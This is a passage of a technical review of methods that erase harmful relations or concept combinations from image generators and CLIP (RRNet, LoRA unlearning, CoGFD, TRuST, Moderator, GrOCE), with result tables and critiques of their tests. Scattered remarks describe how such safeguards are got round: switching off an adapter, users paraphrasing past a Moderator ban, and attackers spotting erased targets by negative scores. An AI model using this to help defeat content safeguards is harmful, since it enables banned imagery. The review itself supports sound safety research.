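In an older study, *Relation Rectification in Diffusion Model*, Wu, Yang and Wang (2024) tried to make Stable Diffusion 2.1 respond to roles by changing its text vectors. The model often drew a bowl on a book when asked for a book on a bowl. They found that the end-of-text states of prompts with swapped objects had a cosine similarity "close to 1", but gave no exact figure. Masking the end-of-text state destroyed the scene, including the relation, whereas masking the words' states changed little.

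In one example, replacing the end-of-text state of "A corgi" with that of "A cat inside the box" produced an image of a corgi inside a box. The animal's identity came from the word "corgi", while the box and the relation came from the end-of-text state.

Their method, RRNet, adds a correction to this state. A small graph network receives the prompt as a directed graph, with an arrow from the first object to the relation and another from the relation to the second object. Swapping the objects reverses the graph, so the network can produce a different correction $h$ for each prompt:

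$$V^*_{\text{eot}} = V_{\text{eot}} + \lambda h, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1 .$$

Wu and colleagues trained one network per relation, using three to five example images for each prompt. They rewarded corrections that helped the generator denoise the matching images and penalised corrections that made the swapped prompt fit the same images. Training took about 20 minutes per relation and left the weights of the encoder and generator unchanged.

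They tested 21 relations (eight positions and 13 actions). They used Qwen-VL-Chat, an image-reading model, to classify each picture as showing the requested direction, the reverse or neither. FID measures how far the generated images are from a set of ordinary photographs, and lower is better. The other columns are percentages.

| | Position correct | Action correct | Objects present | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
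| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 46.7 | 39.9 | 89.8 | 83.7 |
| Text encoder fine-tuned on the example images | 50.9 | 27.3 | 84.4 | 91.9 |
| RRNet, $\lambda = 0.6$ | 69.7 | 50.0 | 97.0 | 100.8 |
| RRNet, $\lambda = 1$ | 72.9 | 49.0 | 97.1 | 110.0 |
| The example images themselves | 84.9 | 61.6 | 100 | – |

At $\lambda = 0.6$, positions improved by 23 points and actions by 10. The judge was unreliable on actions, since it accepted only 61.6% of the example images. Human evaluation was clearer, with 63 evaluators preferring RRNet's images 75.6% of the time and the original model's 17.0%. But image quality got worse, with FID rising from 83.7 to 100.8. Part of that rise may reflect unusual content, because a correct picture of a bowl inside a cloth does not look much like an ordinary photograph.

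The graph already specified who was doing what, and RRNet passed this on to the generator. It did not recover roles hidden in the end-of-text state. The result shows that Stable Diffusion 2.1 can use roles once its text vectors differ enough, but it must also have learned to draw the scene. RRNet separated "a horse rides an astronaut" from the reverse, yet the generator still could not draw a horse riding anything.

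The method may also need changes for other versions of Stable Diffusion. Kim and No's results suggest that in version 1.4, the correction would have to cover the padding states as well.

Later work has corrected object positions without changing the text vectors. *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image* learns a measure of spatial correctness from the generator's internal representations and uses it to steer each image as it forms. This raised spatial accuracy from 7% to 54% in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from 20% to 61% in FLUX.1-dev, so the generators could already draw many of these layouts. If an edit removed a relation only from the text vectors, similar steering might bring it back.

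### Where to aim an edit

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested a safety edit, but their results suggest two ways one could go wrong. Suppose a developer changes the cross-attention weights so that the state for "chasing" gives the same output as the state for "beside". In a generator like the small T5 model, the state for "child" would still carry the relation, so the generator would still draw the dog chasing the child. In a generator that uses the state for "chasing", the edit would work, but it would also prevent images of dogs chasing cats.

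Aiming at the object's word is risky for the opposite reason. When a "lower left" prompt and a second prompt differ only in the relation, the features they share explain 61% of the variation between states for "square". If the unexplained part is unrelated between prompts, the one-target edit described earlier would move the second prompt's state about 59% as far as the first's, even after subtracting the average state. Much of what the edit changed would be the square itself, and a similar edit for "a child drinking wine" would damage pictures of wine.

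An edit confined to the relation's direction would avoid most of this damage, and Wang and colleagues' vector arithmetic suggests that such a direction can exist. The developer would still have to find the direction for an action, rather than a position, in a pretrained generator and limit the change to the harmful participants. RRNet offers one way to limit the change, because its correction depends on which object fills which role. A similar network could push "a dog chasing a child" towards "a dog beside a child" and leave the swapped prompt unchanged. But RRNet is an added component, and anyone who has the model's files could switch it off by setting $\lambda$ to zero.

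## Editing a relation out of CLIP

Anilkumar and colleagues targeted a single relation tuple with a safety edit, changing CLIP's own encoders rather than a network that uses their outputs. They used a harmless stand-in, a kid eating a hamburger. CLIP already scored pictures of this scene as similar to their captions, so a drop in similarity would come from the edit rather than a gap in CLIP's training. They measured only the cosine similarity between pictures and captions, and did not test the edited encoder in an image generator.

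### The graph and the loss

The method starts from a small graph in which objects are nodes and relations are edges. The edge to remove is "eating", between "kid" and "hamburger". The developer then adds edges to keep. Some keep the relation but change one object, such as a kid eating an apple or an adult eating a hamburger. Another keeps both objects but changes the relation, such as a kid beside a hamburger. The design therefore covers the two kinds of neighbour that matter most in a contrast set. It does not cover swapped roles, because Anilkumar and colleagues neither describe their edges as directed, which RRNet's are, nor list a swapped tuple among those to keep.

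They generated the training pictures with one Gemini model and the captions with another. Each part of the loss then raises ("pulls") or lowers ("pushes") the cosine similarity of certain pairs, or holds the model steady, and the weights $w_1$ to $w_5$ set how much each part counts:

$$L = \underbrace{L_{\text{target}} + w_1 L_{\text{reworded}}}_{\text{push}} + \underbrace{w_2 L_{\text{edges}} + w_3 L_{\text{nodes}} + w_4 L_{\text{unrelated}}}_{\text{pull}} + \underbrace{w_5 L_{\text{steady}}}_{\text{hold}} .$$

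| Term | What it does | Illustration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $L_{\text{target}}$ | pushes the target tuple | a kid eating a hamburger |
| $L_{\text{reworded}}$ | pushes reworded versions of the target | a youngster biting into a burger |
| $L_{\text{edges}}$ | pulls safe edges | a kid beside a hamburger |
| $L_{\text{nodes}}$ | pulls safe nodes | a kid; a hamburger |
| $L_{\text{unrelated}}$ | pulls unrelated concepts | a lamp on a table |
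| $L_{\text{steady}}$ | keeps the edited model close to the original | – |

The training changes CLIP through a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapter leaves $W$ fixed and learns two thin matrices whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + BA .$$

If $W$ is 512 by 512, $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, training the adapter adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of 262,144. The one-target cross-attention edit described earlier has the same form, with one column and one row, but the adapter's change can act inside the encoder, where later layers transform it further. The adapter also stays separate from the original weights, so the developer can remove it. Anyone else with the files can too, unless the developer adds $BA$ into $W$ and releases only the result.

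Training ran for three epochs in batches of 32. Anilkumar and colleagues do not report the CLIP version, the number of pictures, the size of the adapter or the weights on the loss terms, so an exact replication would be difficult.

### The measured changes

Three tests checked whether the model had lost the target. One used paraphrases such as "Youngster taking a bite of a meat patty", another put the scene in a new context, such as a futuristic street at night, and the third used stylised pictures, including one imitating Van Gogh. Four more tests checked what the edit should have left intact.

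| Test | Cosine before | Cosine after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase | 0.3010 | −0.3868 | −0.688 |
| New context | 0.2522 | −0.2359 | −0.488 |
| Stylised image | 0.2716 | −0.4296 | −0.701 |
| Single node | 0.2820 | 0.3428 | +0.061 |
| New safe edge | 0.2158 | 0.2607 | +0.045 |
| New safe node | 0.2866 | 0.2981 | +0.012 |
| New neutral edge | 0.3224 | 0.2754 | −0.047 |

The target's similarity fell at least eight times as much as any preserved case's similarity changed, so general damage to CLIP does not explain the result. The paraphrase shares no content word with "kid eating a hamburger", so the edit is not tied to one phrasing, although training also targeted reworded captions.

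The preserved cases are less stable than they look, because CLIP's similarity scores fall in a narrow range. In *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards*, Neece, Smetana and Khazanovich (2026) used the larger CLIP model ViT-L/14 to compare descriptions of accidents with generated pictures of them. Matching pairs averaged 0.243 and mismatched pairs 0.178, a gap of 0.065, which is only slightly more than the largest drift in the table. The gap is unusually small because all their pairs came from road construction, but a shift of 0.05 could still change which caption CLIP ranks first for a picture. Whether it does depends on how the scores of the wrong captions changed, which the reported tests of the edit don't measure because they only pair pictures with captions that fit them.

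As a baseline, Anilkumar and colleagues trained with only the push on the target, $L_{\text{target}}$. This version forgot the target but did the most damage to things that should have survived. Leaving out the consistency term also increased the drift of single objects, and the push on reworded captions helped the forgetting extend to paraphrases. So the pull and consistency terms help, but a comparison with a push-only edit can't show how precise the full edit is, because almost any attempt at preservation would look better.

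### The missing neighbours

Applied to this edit, the contrast set has large gaps.

| Row | Hamburger version | Reported evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Target | a kid eating a hamburger | suppressed in new contexts and on stylised pictures |
| (b) Paraphrase | a youngster taking a bite of a meat patty | suppressed |
| (c) Same participants, harmless relation | a kid beside a hamburger | no example |
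| (d) Same relation, other participants | an adult eating a hamburger; a kid eating an apple | no example |
| (e) Swapped roles | no sensible swap | none |
| (f) Unrelated relation | people drinking coffee | little change |

As examples of the preserved cases, Anilkumar and colleagues give a happy child, a delicious hamburger, people drinking coffee and the Eiffel Tower. None contains both a child and a hamburger, so none keeps the participants and changes only the relation. The "new safe edge" test could in principle have been such a case, since the graph includes an edge of that kind, but they give no example of one.

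Suppose the edited model decides whether to suppress a caption by checking it for a kid, eating and a hamburger. The examples cover four of the eight possible combinations: all three together, a kid alone, a hamburger alone, and none. The model could suppress or keep each of the other four, so $2^4 = 16$ rules fit the results. One rule suppresses only captions with all three. Another suppresses every caption with a kid and a hamburger, whatever the kid is doing, and a third suppresses every caption about eating.

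Even the narrowest of these rules only checks for words, so it would also suppress "a kid watching a woman eat a hamburger", although the kid isn't eating. A precise edit fits the reported numbers as well as any of the 16 rules does.

Damage is also most likely among the untested neighbours. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) analyses two simplified cases of unlearning, which means making a trained model forget something. In these cases, when training pushes a model away from one example, the side effects concentrate on other examples whose representations point in a similar direction. The push-only loss works in much the same way. In CLIP, "a kid beside a hamburger" is surely much closer to the target than the Eiffel Tower is, so finding the Eiffel Tower undamaged is little evidence that the kid caption is undamaged too.

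Anilkumar and colleagues recognise the gap and propose, as future work, a benchmark to check whether a model that has forgotten a child drinking wine can still generate a child holding a wine glass. A first version could be run without a generator, by pairing pictures of children eating hamburgers and pictures of children beside hamburgers with captions for both scenes, then comparing all four similarities before and after the edit. The scores from before the edit matter because the original CLIP may barely distinguish the two captions.

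### What a negative cosine means

The negative values after the edit are unusual. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), who introduced the CLIPScore metric in *CLIPScore*, never observed a negative cosine similarity between a picture and a caption with CLIP ViT-B/32. Values generally ran from about 0 to 0.4. The metric replaces negative values with zero, so it would give the edited target the same score as a pair with a cosine of zero.

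The usual similarity of unrelated pairs varies between set-ups. It was 0.178 in the construction pictures, while *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports an average near zero between images and captions from MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Similarities of −0.24 to −0.43 are far too low, on either baseline, for a pair that the model merely fails to connect.

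*MultiDelete for Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Cheng and Amiri, 2023) defines a pair as forgotten when it is indistinguishable from unrelated pairs, so if CLIP had forgotten that the caption goes with the picture, the two should score like any unrelated pair. The edited CLIP fails this test because it scores the pair lower than unrelated pairs, whereas the unedited model scores it higher. If only the target scores below zero, a cut-off at zero would pick it out, and the edited model would detect kids eating hamburgers better than the original.

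This problem is known in unlearning research as the Streisand effect. *LoTUS* (2025), which deals with image classifiers, discusses the risk that forcing a model to be as wrong as possible about the forgotten examples makes them easier for an attacker to notice. With CLIP, an attacker could run many captions through the edited model and look for negative scores. These scores arise because a loss that pushes down the raw cosine keeps falling until the cosine reaches −1. A developer could stop the push at the level $b$ of unrelated pairs by using $\max(0, \cos - b)$ instead.

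The model could also reach such values in training without learning anything about the relation. CLIP's image embeddings cluster together, and the SpLiCE analysis found an average cosine of about 0.3 within each modality. If $m$ is the average of the image vectors, its squared length is roughly the average cosine between two images, so $\lVert m \rVert \approx \sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$. A caption vector $u$ of length 1 has an average cosine of $u \cdot m$ with all images, which can go as low as −0.55. Training could therefore reach −0.43 by turning the caption vector away from images in general.

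If that happened, "a kid eating a hamburger" would also score below zero against a picture of the Eiffel Tower. The stylised-image test would then add little, because any picture would score low against that caption. Comparing the edited caption with unrelated pictures would settle this, but the reported results don't include this comparison.

A successful edit would lower the similarity scores of the targeted pictures, so whether it helps depends on how CLIP is used. Anilkumar and colleagues point out that encoders like CLIP often sit upstream of safety filters. If a filter flags pictures that are similar to the text "a child drinking wine", those pictures would score low after the edit and pass. The edit would do harm in such a filter unless the developer rebuilt it to look for the unusually low scores. It could help in a search engine that should not return such pictures for that query,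 or perhaps in a generator.

### Unlearning pairs and unlearning relations

Earlier work on unlearning in image-text models had a different target, though it can use similar terms. Cheng and Amiri remove the association between an image and its paired text. They tested their method on ALBEF and BLIP, two other image-text models. A model can unlearn the pairing of a particular photograph with the caption "a dog chasing a child" without representing who is chasing whom.

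Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) edited CLIP itself in *CLIPErase*, using a loss similar to the one in the hamburger experiment. One part of the loss minimises the dot product between pictures and texts to be forgotten, which they expect to end at zero or below. Another repeats CLIP's ordinary training on the data to keep, and a third penalises departures from the original model's outputs. They targeted object classes and concepts, such as apples. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled photographs, accuracy on the forgotten classes fell from 86% to 0%, while accuracy on the others rose from 73% to 91%. The rise suggests that the edit also trained the model further on the classes it was supposed to leave alone, which could hide some damage.

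The results were worse on ordinary captions. Yang and colleagues used Flickr30K, a set of photographs with human-written captions, and made CLIP forget every pair that mentioned a chosen concept. CLIP ranked the right picture first for 28.6% of the forgotten captions before the edit and 3.4% after it. For the captions it was meant to keep, the share fell from 22.8% to 17.7%. So even when the target was a concept, which CLIP represents comparatively well, the edit reduced retrieval accuracy on the remaining captions by about a fifth.

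Their experiment with Stable Diffusion is useful here because the hamburger edit has no equivalent experiment. They replaced the generator's text encoder with the edited one and used an object detector to look for the erased object. Apples appeared in 2% of images, down from 100%, and bicycles in 8%, down from 90%. The loss had applied only to pooled embeddings, but Stable Diffusion uses the token states, so the edit must have changed those too. A relation edit might carry over to the generator in the same way. One prompt described a woman with an apple in her hand beside a display of fruit. Example images show that other objects survived, but the main results give no detection rates for them. Detection rates also wouldn't show whether the woman was still holding anything.

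### Why an encoder edit could still be precise

The identical-code argument does not limit an edit inside the encoder. Training could move the encodings of "a kid eating a hamburger" and "a kid beside a hamburger" far apart, even if the original CLIP put them almost together.

The two captions would have to end up quite far apart. In the paraphrase test, the angle between picture and caption grew from about 72° to 113°, if the average cosines are treated as one typical pair. Between them, the caption and picture vectors must have turned by at least 40°. Garg and Shani's cosine of 0.992 between captions that differ in a relation corresponds to an angle of only 7°. If only the text encoder changed and the harmless caption stayed where it was, the two captions would end up at least 33° apart, compared with 19° for Garg and Shani's captions that differ in a colour. Short captions probably start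 further apart than their long ones, and changes to the image encoder may account for part of the turn, but a precise edit would still have to make CLIP much more sensitive to this relation than it was.

Training can increase such differences, at least for attributes. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained their single matrix on CLIP's text embeddings, captions with swapped attributes became less similar to the originals. The matrix amplified a difference that the embeddings already held. The results are more mixed for relations, since Kang and colleagues' fine-tuning left CLIP at chance on spatial captions.

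The adapter's position and the training data would determine whether the hamburger edit used this freedom. Anilkumar and colleagues allow the adapter on any attention or projection layer. If it changed only the last projection, which maps the end-of-text state into the shared space, the edit would be linear and would again depend on a difference that the earlier layers had preserved. The loss rewards the model for separating "eating" from "beside" only if the safe edges include pictures and captions of kids beside hamburgers, with enough weight to matter. Without them, the model could satisfy the loss just as well by suppressing every caption that mentions both a kid and a hamburger, which is probably easier to learn.

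## Editing concept combinations out of image generators

Most edits to image generators, unlike the hamburger edit, have targeted something simpler than a relation tuple. Nie and colleagues target concept combinations, which are sets of concepts that appear together, with no record of which one does what. Their method, CoGFD, reduces "kids drink wine" to the set {kid, drink, wine}. It reduces "children work in a factory" to {child, factory worker}, which describes a child on a school trip talking to a factory worker equally well.

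### How CoGFD separates a combination from its parts

If a developer erased only "kids drink wine", the generator could still draw "boys drink beer", which also shows underage drinking. CoGFD therefore begins with two GPT-4 agents that build a graph of related combinations. One agent lists combinations that mean the same as the target ("children consume wine"), combinations it counts as included in the target ("minor imbibes wine"), and the single concepts that make up the target. The other agent checks the list, and in the wine graph it changed "youth drinks beverage" to "youth drinks alcoholic beverages". Without that correction, training would have discouraged images of teenagers drinking anything. The agents then repeat the process from the new combinations.

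CoGFD next fine-tunes the generator's cross-attention layers. Let $D(p)$ be the total distance between the noise predictions of the model in training and those of a frozen copy, for prompt $p$ over the early denoising steps. For each combination $m$ in the graph, made up of the single concepts $c_1, \dots, c_k$, the loss is

$$L = \alpha\, e^{-D(m)} + (1-\alpha)\, e^{D(c_1) + \dots + D(c_k)} .$$

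The first term shrinks as the prediction for the combination moves away from the original, and the second grows if the predictions for "kid", "drink" or "wine" change.

Nie and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.1$, which gives the single concepts much more weight than the combination. Every distance is zero at the start, so $L = 1$. If training ends with a lower loss, then $0.9\,e^{S} < 1$, where $S$ is the total drift of the single concepts, so $S$ must be below $\ln(1/0.9) \approx 0.105$. The drift of the combination has no such limit. The push on the combination also weakens as it drifts, unlike the push on the raw cosine in the hamburger edit. Once $D(m)$ reaches 5, the first term is below 0.001, so further drift barely lowers the loss.

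The loss does not specify what the model should draw for "kids drink wine", so any prediction far enough from the original satisfies it. It also does not protect the harmless neighbours that matter most for a relation, such as a kid beside a wine bottle, a woman drinking wine or a kid drinking milk. Anilkumar and colleagues' graph includes such combinations as edges to keep, and CoGFD could include them too by adding their distances to the second term.

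In a generator that uses CLIP, a conjunction is easier to edit out than a relation, because the edit only has to detect that several things are present together. A purely linear edit could not detect this if prompt encodings were sums of word vectors. But the cross-attention layers are part of a nonlinear network, so training them can change the combination more than its parts.

### Why the early steps matter

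Denoising sets an image's broad structure first and its fine detail later. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) reports the same pattern in how attention to the prompt's words changes across steps. Nie and colleagues reasoned that whether two concepts appear together is part of the broad structure, so training should target the early steps.

They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by training on different ranges of denoising steps, which run from 1000 (pure noise) down to 0. The scores are CLIPScores, scaled so that a cosine of 1 would be 100.

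| Steps used in training | Erased combinations | Their single concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (unedited model) | 33.13 | 31.40 |
| 250 to 0 | 30.97 | 30.24 |
| 500 to 250 | 31.05 | 30.09 |
| 750 to 500 | 29.57 | 29.90 |
| 1000 to 750 | 22.38 | 29.75 |
| 1000 to 990 | 23.09 | 30.05 |

Training on the first quarter of denoising lowered the combinations' score by almost 11 points and the single concepts' score by less than two. Training on just the first 1% produced nearly the whole effect. *TRCE* (2025), another erasure method, also adjusts only early denoising to steer images away from unsafe content, and reports little change to the rest of the image.

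The links from a combination to its parts were just as important. Without them, CoGFD had no way to identify which single concepts to preserve. The combinations' score fell a little further, to 20.77, but the single concepts' score dropped to 25.02. This is close to the result of ordinary erasure, which removes the single concepts along with the combination.

All of these scores come from combinations of an object and a painting style, such as a cat in sketch style. A style can't act or be acted on in a scene, so the results show that CoGFD can separate things that occur together, but not whether it can distinguish who does what. CLIPScore's insensitivity to relations matters little for such pairs, because CLIP can usually detect whether a picture contains a cat.

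### What survives when two prompts share a part

Nie and colleagues then erased 100 object-style pairs, one at a time, and checked the other pairs with classifiers that recognise objects and styles. If they had erased "cat in sketch style", for example, they could check whether the classifiers still recognised cats in other styles and the sketch style in images of other things. The table gives the percentage that the classifiers recognised. ESD fine-tunes a generator to avoid a concept, while SalUn fine-tunes only the weights that seem most relevant to the concept.

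| Method | Object, shared with the erased pair | Object, nothing shared | Style, shared with the erased pair | Style, nothing shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited model | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| CoGFD | 93.7 | 94.6 | 92.2 | 97.5 |
| SalUn | 91.6 | 91.4 | 42.8 | 89.1 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 87.3 | 89.5 | 73.1 | 85.7 |
| ESD | 47.5 | 80.2 | 41.1 | 83.0 |

CoGFD did best in every column. ESD lost about half of the shared objects and damaged pairs that shared nothing with the target. SalUn kept the objects but lost more than half of the shared styles, so it seems to have removed a combination mainly by removing its style.

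Nie and colleagues trained each model until the classifiers recognised neither the object nor the style in images for the erased prompt. This made the test harder than necessary, because drawing a cat in another style would already break up the combination. CoGFD had to remove the cat as well, yet other prompts still produced cats, which suggests that the edit depends on the whole prompt rather than simply deleting the object. Under the equivalent rule for a relation, "a child drinking wine" would have to produce neither a child nor wine, even though an image of a child beside a wine bottle would be harmless.

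### Ten harmful themes

Nie and colleagues also built a dataset called HarmfulCmb to test whether an edit covers a whole theme. It has ten themes:

- underage drinking, smoking, driving, labour and weapon use
- drunk driving
- weapons in schools
- smoking during pregnancy
- Muslims with pork
- Muslims with alcohol

Each theme has 100 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned the model on one, such as "Child drinking wine", and tested it on the other 99, with five images per prompt. People then judged whether each of the 495 images fitted the theme. On all ten themes, CoGFD left fewer inappropriate images than the five other methods.

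People can see who is drinking, so this test could detect a relation. But all the test prompts were harmful, so a model that no longer drew anyone holding a glass would have done very well on underage drinking. The comparison also includes no count for the unedited model. CoGFD's graph supplied many combinations for each theme, while the other methods worked from the one they were given, so part of its lead may come from having a longer list of things to erase rather than from its training loss.

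The dataset treats some harms as co-occurrences of concepts. It counts "Underage teen with a cocktail" as underage drinking, although the prompt doesn't mention drinking. It also counts "Group of Muslims discussing a pork-based meal" as harmful, although the prompt doesn't say that anyone eats the meal.

A smaller experiment shows most clearly that CoGFD removes the co-occurrence of two concepts. Nie and colleagues erased the combination of a child and flowers, then tested prompts for a child smelling a flower, a kid picking flowers and a kid wearing a flower crown. They counted the loss of all three as good generalisation. The child and the flowers have a different relation in each prompt, so the edit was not limited to one relation. Prompts for a child playing with a ball or for flowers in a vase still worked. The edited model also changed little on ordinary captions, where the average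 CLIPScore fell from 30.90 to 30.74.

### An independent test on a larger model

CoGFD performed much worse when other researchers tested it. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied it to SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, with ten pairs of concepts that are harmless alone. Their benchmark includes pairs such as a syringe and white powder. An automated classifier judged whether each image contained both concepts and whether it was unsafe.

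| Share of images, in percent | SDXL | After CoGFD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful combination avoided | 22.75 | 37.57 |
| Both concepts of the erased pair present | 81.28 | 69.64 |
| Harmful combination avoided, among images with both concepts | 6.22 | 11.78 |
| Single concept present when requested alone | 95.93 | 95.44 |
| Both concepts present, for pairs unrelated to the erased one | 88.52 | 74.48 |

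More than 60% of the images for the erased pairs were still harmful. About three quarters of the improvement came from images that were missing at least one of the two concepts. Images that showed both were nearly as likely to be harmful as before the edit.

The bottom row is more troubling, because prompts for unrelated pairs lost 14 points, slightly more than prompts for the erased pairs, while single concepts hardly changed. The edit may have made SDXL worse at putting any two things in one picture. But this score fell by at least ten points with all nine defences that Zhang and colleagues tried, including a system prompt that doesn't change the weights, so some of the drop may come from how they ran the test. They also used default settings and note that most of the methods were designed for an older model, so a version of CoGFD tuned for SDXL might do better.

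### TRuST and the cat on the table

The next attempt tries to be more selective about which weights to change. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, introduce TRuST, which looks for the individual cross-attention weights that matter most to the target. The model first generates an image $I_c$ for the target prompt $c$. TRuST then selects each weight $\theta_i$ for which

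$$\left| \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CLIPScore}(I_c, c)}{\partial \theta_i} \right| > \mu + 2\sigma ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these gradients. In other words, it picks weights whose small changes would most affect how well the image matches the prompt. It updates only those weights, then repeats the selection, because the relevant weights change as training proceeds.

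TRuST can weaken the target in two ways. The harder one penalises the number of selected weights. The softer one, which Mansi and colleagues recommend for combinations, makes the model's noise prediction less sensitive to those weights. Both add standard denoising training on everyday photographs to preserve the rest of the model.

CLIPScore barely reflects relations, so the weights with the largest gradients for "Boy holding a Gun" should mostly be those that help draw boys or guns. Selecting weights by the difference between the scores for "boy holding a gun" and "boy beside a gun" might work better, though CLIP often gets such differences wrong too.

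Mansi and colleagues assume that the text encoder is "optimally trained" and leave it unchanged. That assumption may not matter much for the generator, which uses all the token states, but it matters more for choosing weights, because CLIPScore uses only the pooled embedding.

In their comparison on combinations, TRuST lowered CLIPScores for the target combinations more than CoGFD did and kept scores for the single concepts higher. The softer version of TRuST needed 60 training steps, compared with CoGFD's 150. Its score on one erased combination fell from 31.32 to 19.34, while its score on other prompts fell only to 30.43. After it erased four combinations together ("Boy holding a Gun", "Drunk person driving a Car", "Child drinking Alcohol" and "Pregnant Woman drinking Alcohol"), it scored 21.09 on the erased combinations and 30.72 on other prompts.

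The 12-point fall in CLIPScore suggests that the edit changed more than the relation. If it had changed only the relation, so that the boy stood beside the gun, the score would probably have moved very little. The images must have lost a participant or stopped making sense. Mansi and colleagues report that the harder version of the edit can make an image for the erased prompt meaningless, and that the softer version sometimes suppresses one of the concepts.

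They also test "conditional concepts", where the aim is to erase one arrangement of some objects and keep another. The main example is confusing because the text lists "Boy holding a Gun" both as the erased prompt and as a related prompt that survives. The same prompt is in the list of erased combinations, so it was almost certainly the target, and listing it as a survivor is probably a mistake. The example therefore doesn't show which other arrangement of a boy and a gun the model could still draw.

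In a second, much more useful example, Mansi and colleagues erased "Cat on the Table" and report that the model could still draw "Cat under the Table". The prompts differ only in the relation, which makes this the clearest test of row (c) of the contrast set for an edited generator. They scored four examples of this kind with TIFA, and scores dropped for the erased arrangement but stayed close to the original model's for the others.

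TIFA can detect the relation if one of its questions is whether the cat is under the table. However, it averages over questions, so if the other two are whether there is a cat and whether there is a table, a picture of a cat *on* the table still scores two thirds for the "under" prompt. The original model may also have misplaced many of the cats, and the edited model would then match its score by making the same mistakes. Scoring only the relation question would give a clearer result.

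Even a perfect result here would not prove that TRuST had erased a relation, because an edit that suppressed every prompt containing "cat", "on" and "table" would also leave "a cat under a table" intact. That edit would wrongly suppress "a cat beside a table on a rug", which contains the same three words in a different arrangement. Swapping the objects would not be a useful test, since a generator is unlikely to draw a table on a cat even without the edit.

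### Policies that name a context

An earlier system, *Moderator* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), lets the developer describe the scene in more detail, using a small policy language with separate slots for an object, an action and a style. For example, a policy can remove the object "Tom Hanks" when the action is "advertises McDonald" and leave other pictures of Tom Hanks alone. The language has no slot for who performs the action, so readers must infer that Tom Hanks is the one advertising. The other participant appears only in the text for the action.

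Moderator carries out a policy by arithmetic on weights. It has the model generate images of the unwanted scene, fine-tunes a copy on them, and records how the weights changed. This change is called a task vector. Subtracting it makes the model worse at the scene, but would also make it worse at Tom Hanks and at advertisements. Moderator therefore computes task vectors for the parts as well and adds them back:

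$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + s\,(\tau_A + \tau_B - \tau_{AB}), \qquad 0 < s \le 1 .$$

Here $\tau_A$ is the vector for "Tom Hanks", $\tau_B$ the one for "advertises McDonald" and $\tau_{AB}$ the one for both together. Suppose $\tau_{AB} = \tau_A + \tau_B + \tau_{\text{int}}$, where $\tau_{\text{int}}$ is whatever the combination adds to its parts. The formula then subtracts exactly $s\,\tau_{\text{int}}$. This remainder is an appealing target for a relation edit because it should contain the link between the parts, but it should also contain everything else that is special about the combined images, such as a typical background, as well as random differences between training runs. If task vectors simply added up, $\tau_{\text{int}}$ would be zero and the edit would do nothing.

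Moderator can also replace an action, as in a test policy that changed "kisses" to "hugs" in "Einstein kisses people". The policy keeps the participants and specifies a replacement relation, which CoGFD's loss never does. Moderator builds its training data by pairing the original prompt with images generated from the altered prompt.

The evaluation used ten harmful prompts, ten related prompts and ten unrelated ones. The average CLIP score for the harmful prompts fell from above 0.75 to below 0.10, while scores for the related and unrelated prompts stayed steady. These scores cannot be raw cosines. In the Tom Hanks example, the related prompts were "Tom Hanks" and "advertise McDonald". "Advertise McDonald" partly tests row (d), because it keeps the action without its usual participant. Neither prompt keeps both Tom Hanks and McDonald's while changing the relation between them, so a picture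 of Tom Hanks eating at McDonald's remains untested.

Wang and colleagues also captioned images and had a language model rate how harmful the captions were. A caption can mention an action, so this score could in principle reflect a relation, but it measures harm and not whether the requested relation is present.

The user studies exposed failures that the average scores did not show. To stop the model from drawing Einstein giving the middle finger, one participant wrote a policy that replaced "Einstein" with "a bear". The edited model passed all 20 of its test prompts, ten harmful and ten benign, but later drew other people as bears. Replacing Einstein with "a different person" worked well. In another task, users got around a ban on Einstein kissing people by describing the kiss in detail. This kind of edit could therefore change images of people it was not meant to affect and still miss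 paraphrases of the banned request.

### Deleting the word for an action

*GrOCE* (Han, Ge and colleagues, 2025) edits the prompt without changing the generator's weights. It builds a graph of words with similar CLIP embeddings and finds the cluster around the target, such as "grizzly" and "panda" for "bear". It then drops matching words from the prompt and encodes what remains.

They show that this works for actions. After they erase "run", the prompt "The little boy is running" no longer produces a running boy, though the only evidence for this is example images. When they erased shooting together with violence and pornography, the CLIPScore for shooting fell from 27.37 to 16.23. CLIPScore can show that an image no longer resembles "shooting", but not who was shooting whom.

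GrOCE preserves unrelated concepts almost perfectly because it changes only prompts that contain a matching word. For any other prompt, the generator produces the same image as before, which is why Han and colleagues report an FID of exactly zero for unrelated concepts.

The design also guarantees failure on the relation rows. A developer could erase "drinking" to stop "a child drinking wine", but "a woman drinking wine" would also lose its verb. Erasing "chasing" would remove the action from both "a dog chasing a child" and "a child chasing a dog". A rule could delete the verb only when "dog" and "child" are both present, but it would still treat the two prompts alike. Deleting the verb may not be enough, because the generator may fill in the missing action when given only "child" and "wine".

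### Which rows the tests covered

The table lists the evidence for each row of the contrast set. "Partial" means a test covered something similar to the row but not the row itself.

| Row | CoGFD | TRuST | Moderator | GrOCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Target | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (b) Paraphrase | yes, judged by people | none for combinations | partial, from user attempts | partial, example images |
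| (c) Same participants, harmless relation | none | cat under the table | none reported | none reported |
| (d) Same relation, other participants | partial, object-style pairs | none reported | partial, action without the participant | none reported |
| (e) Swapped roles | none | none | none | none |
| (f) Unrelated content | yes | yes | yes | yes |
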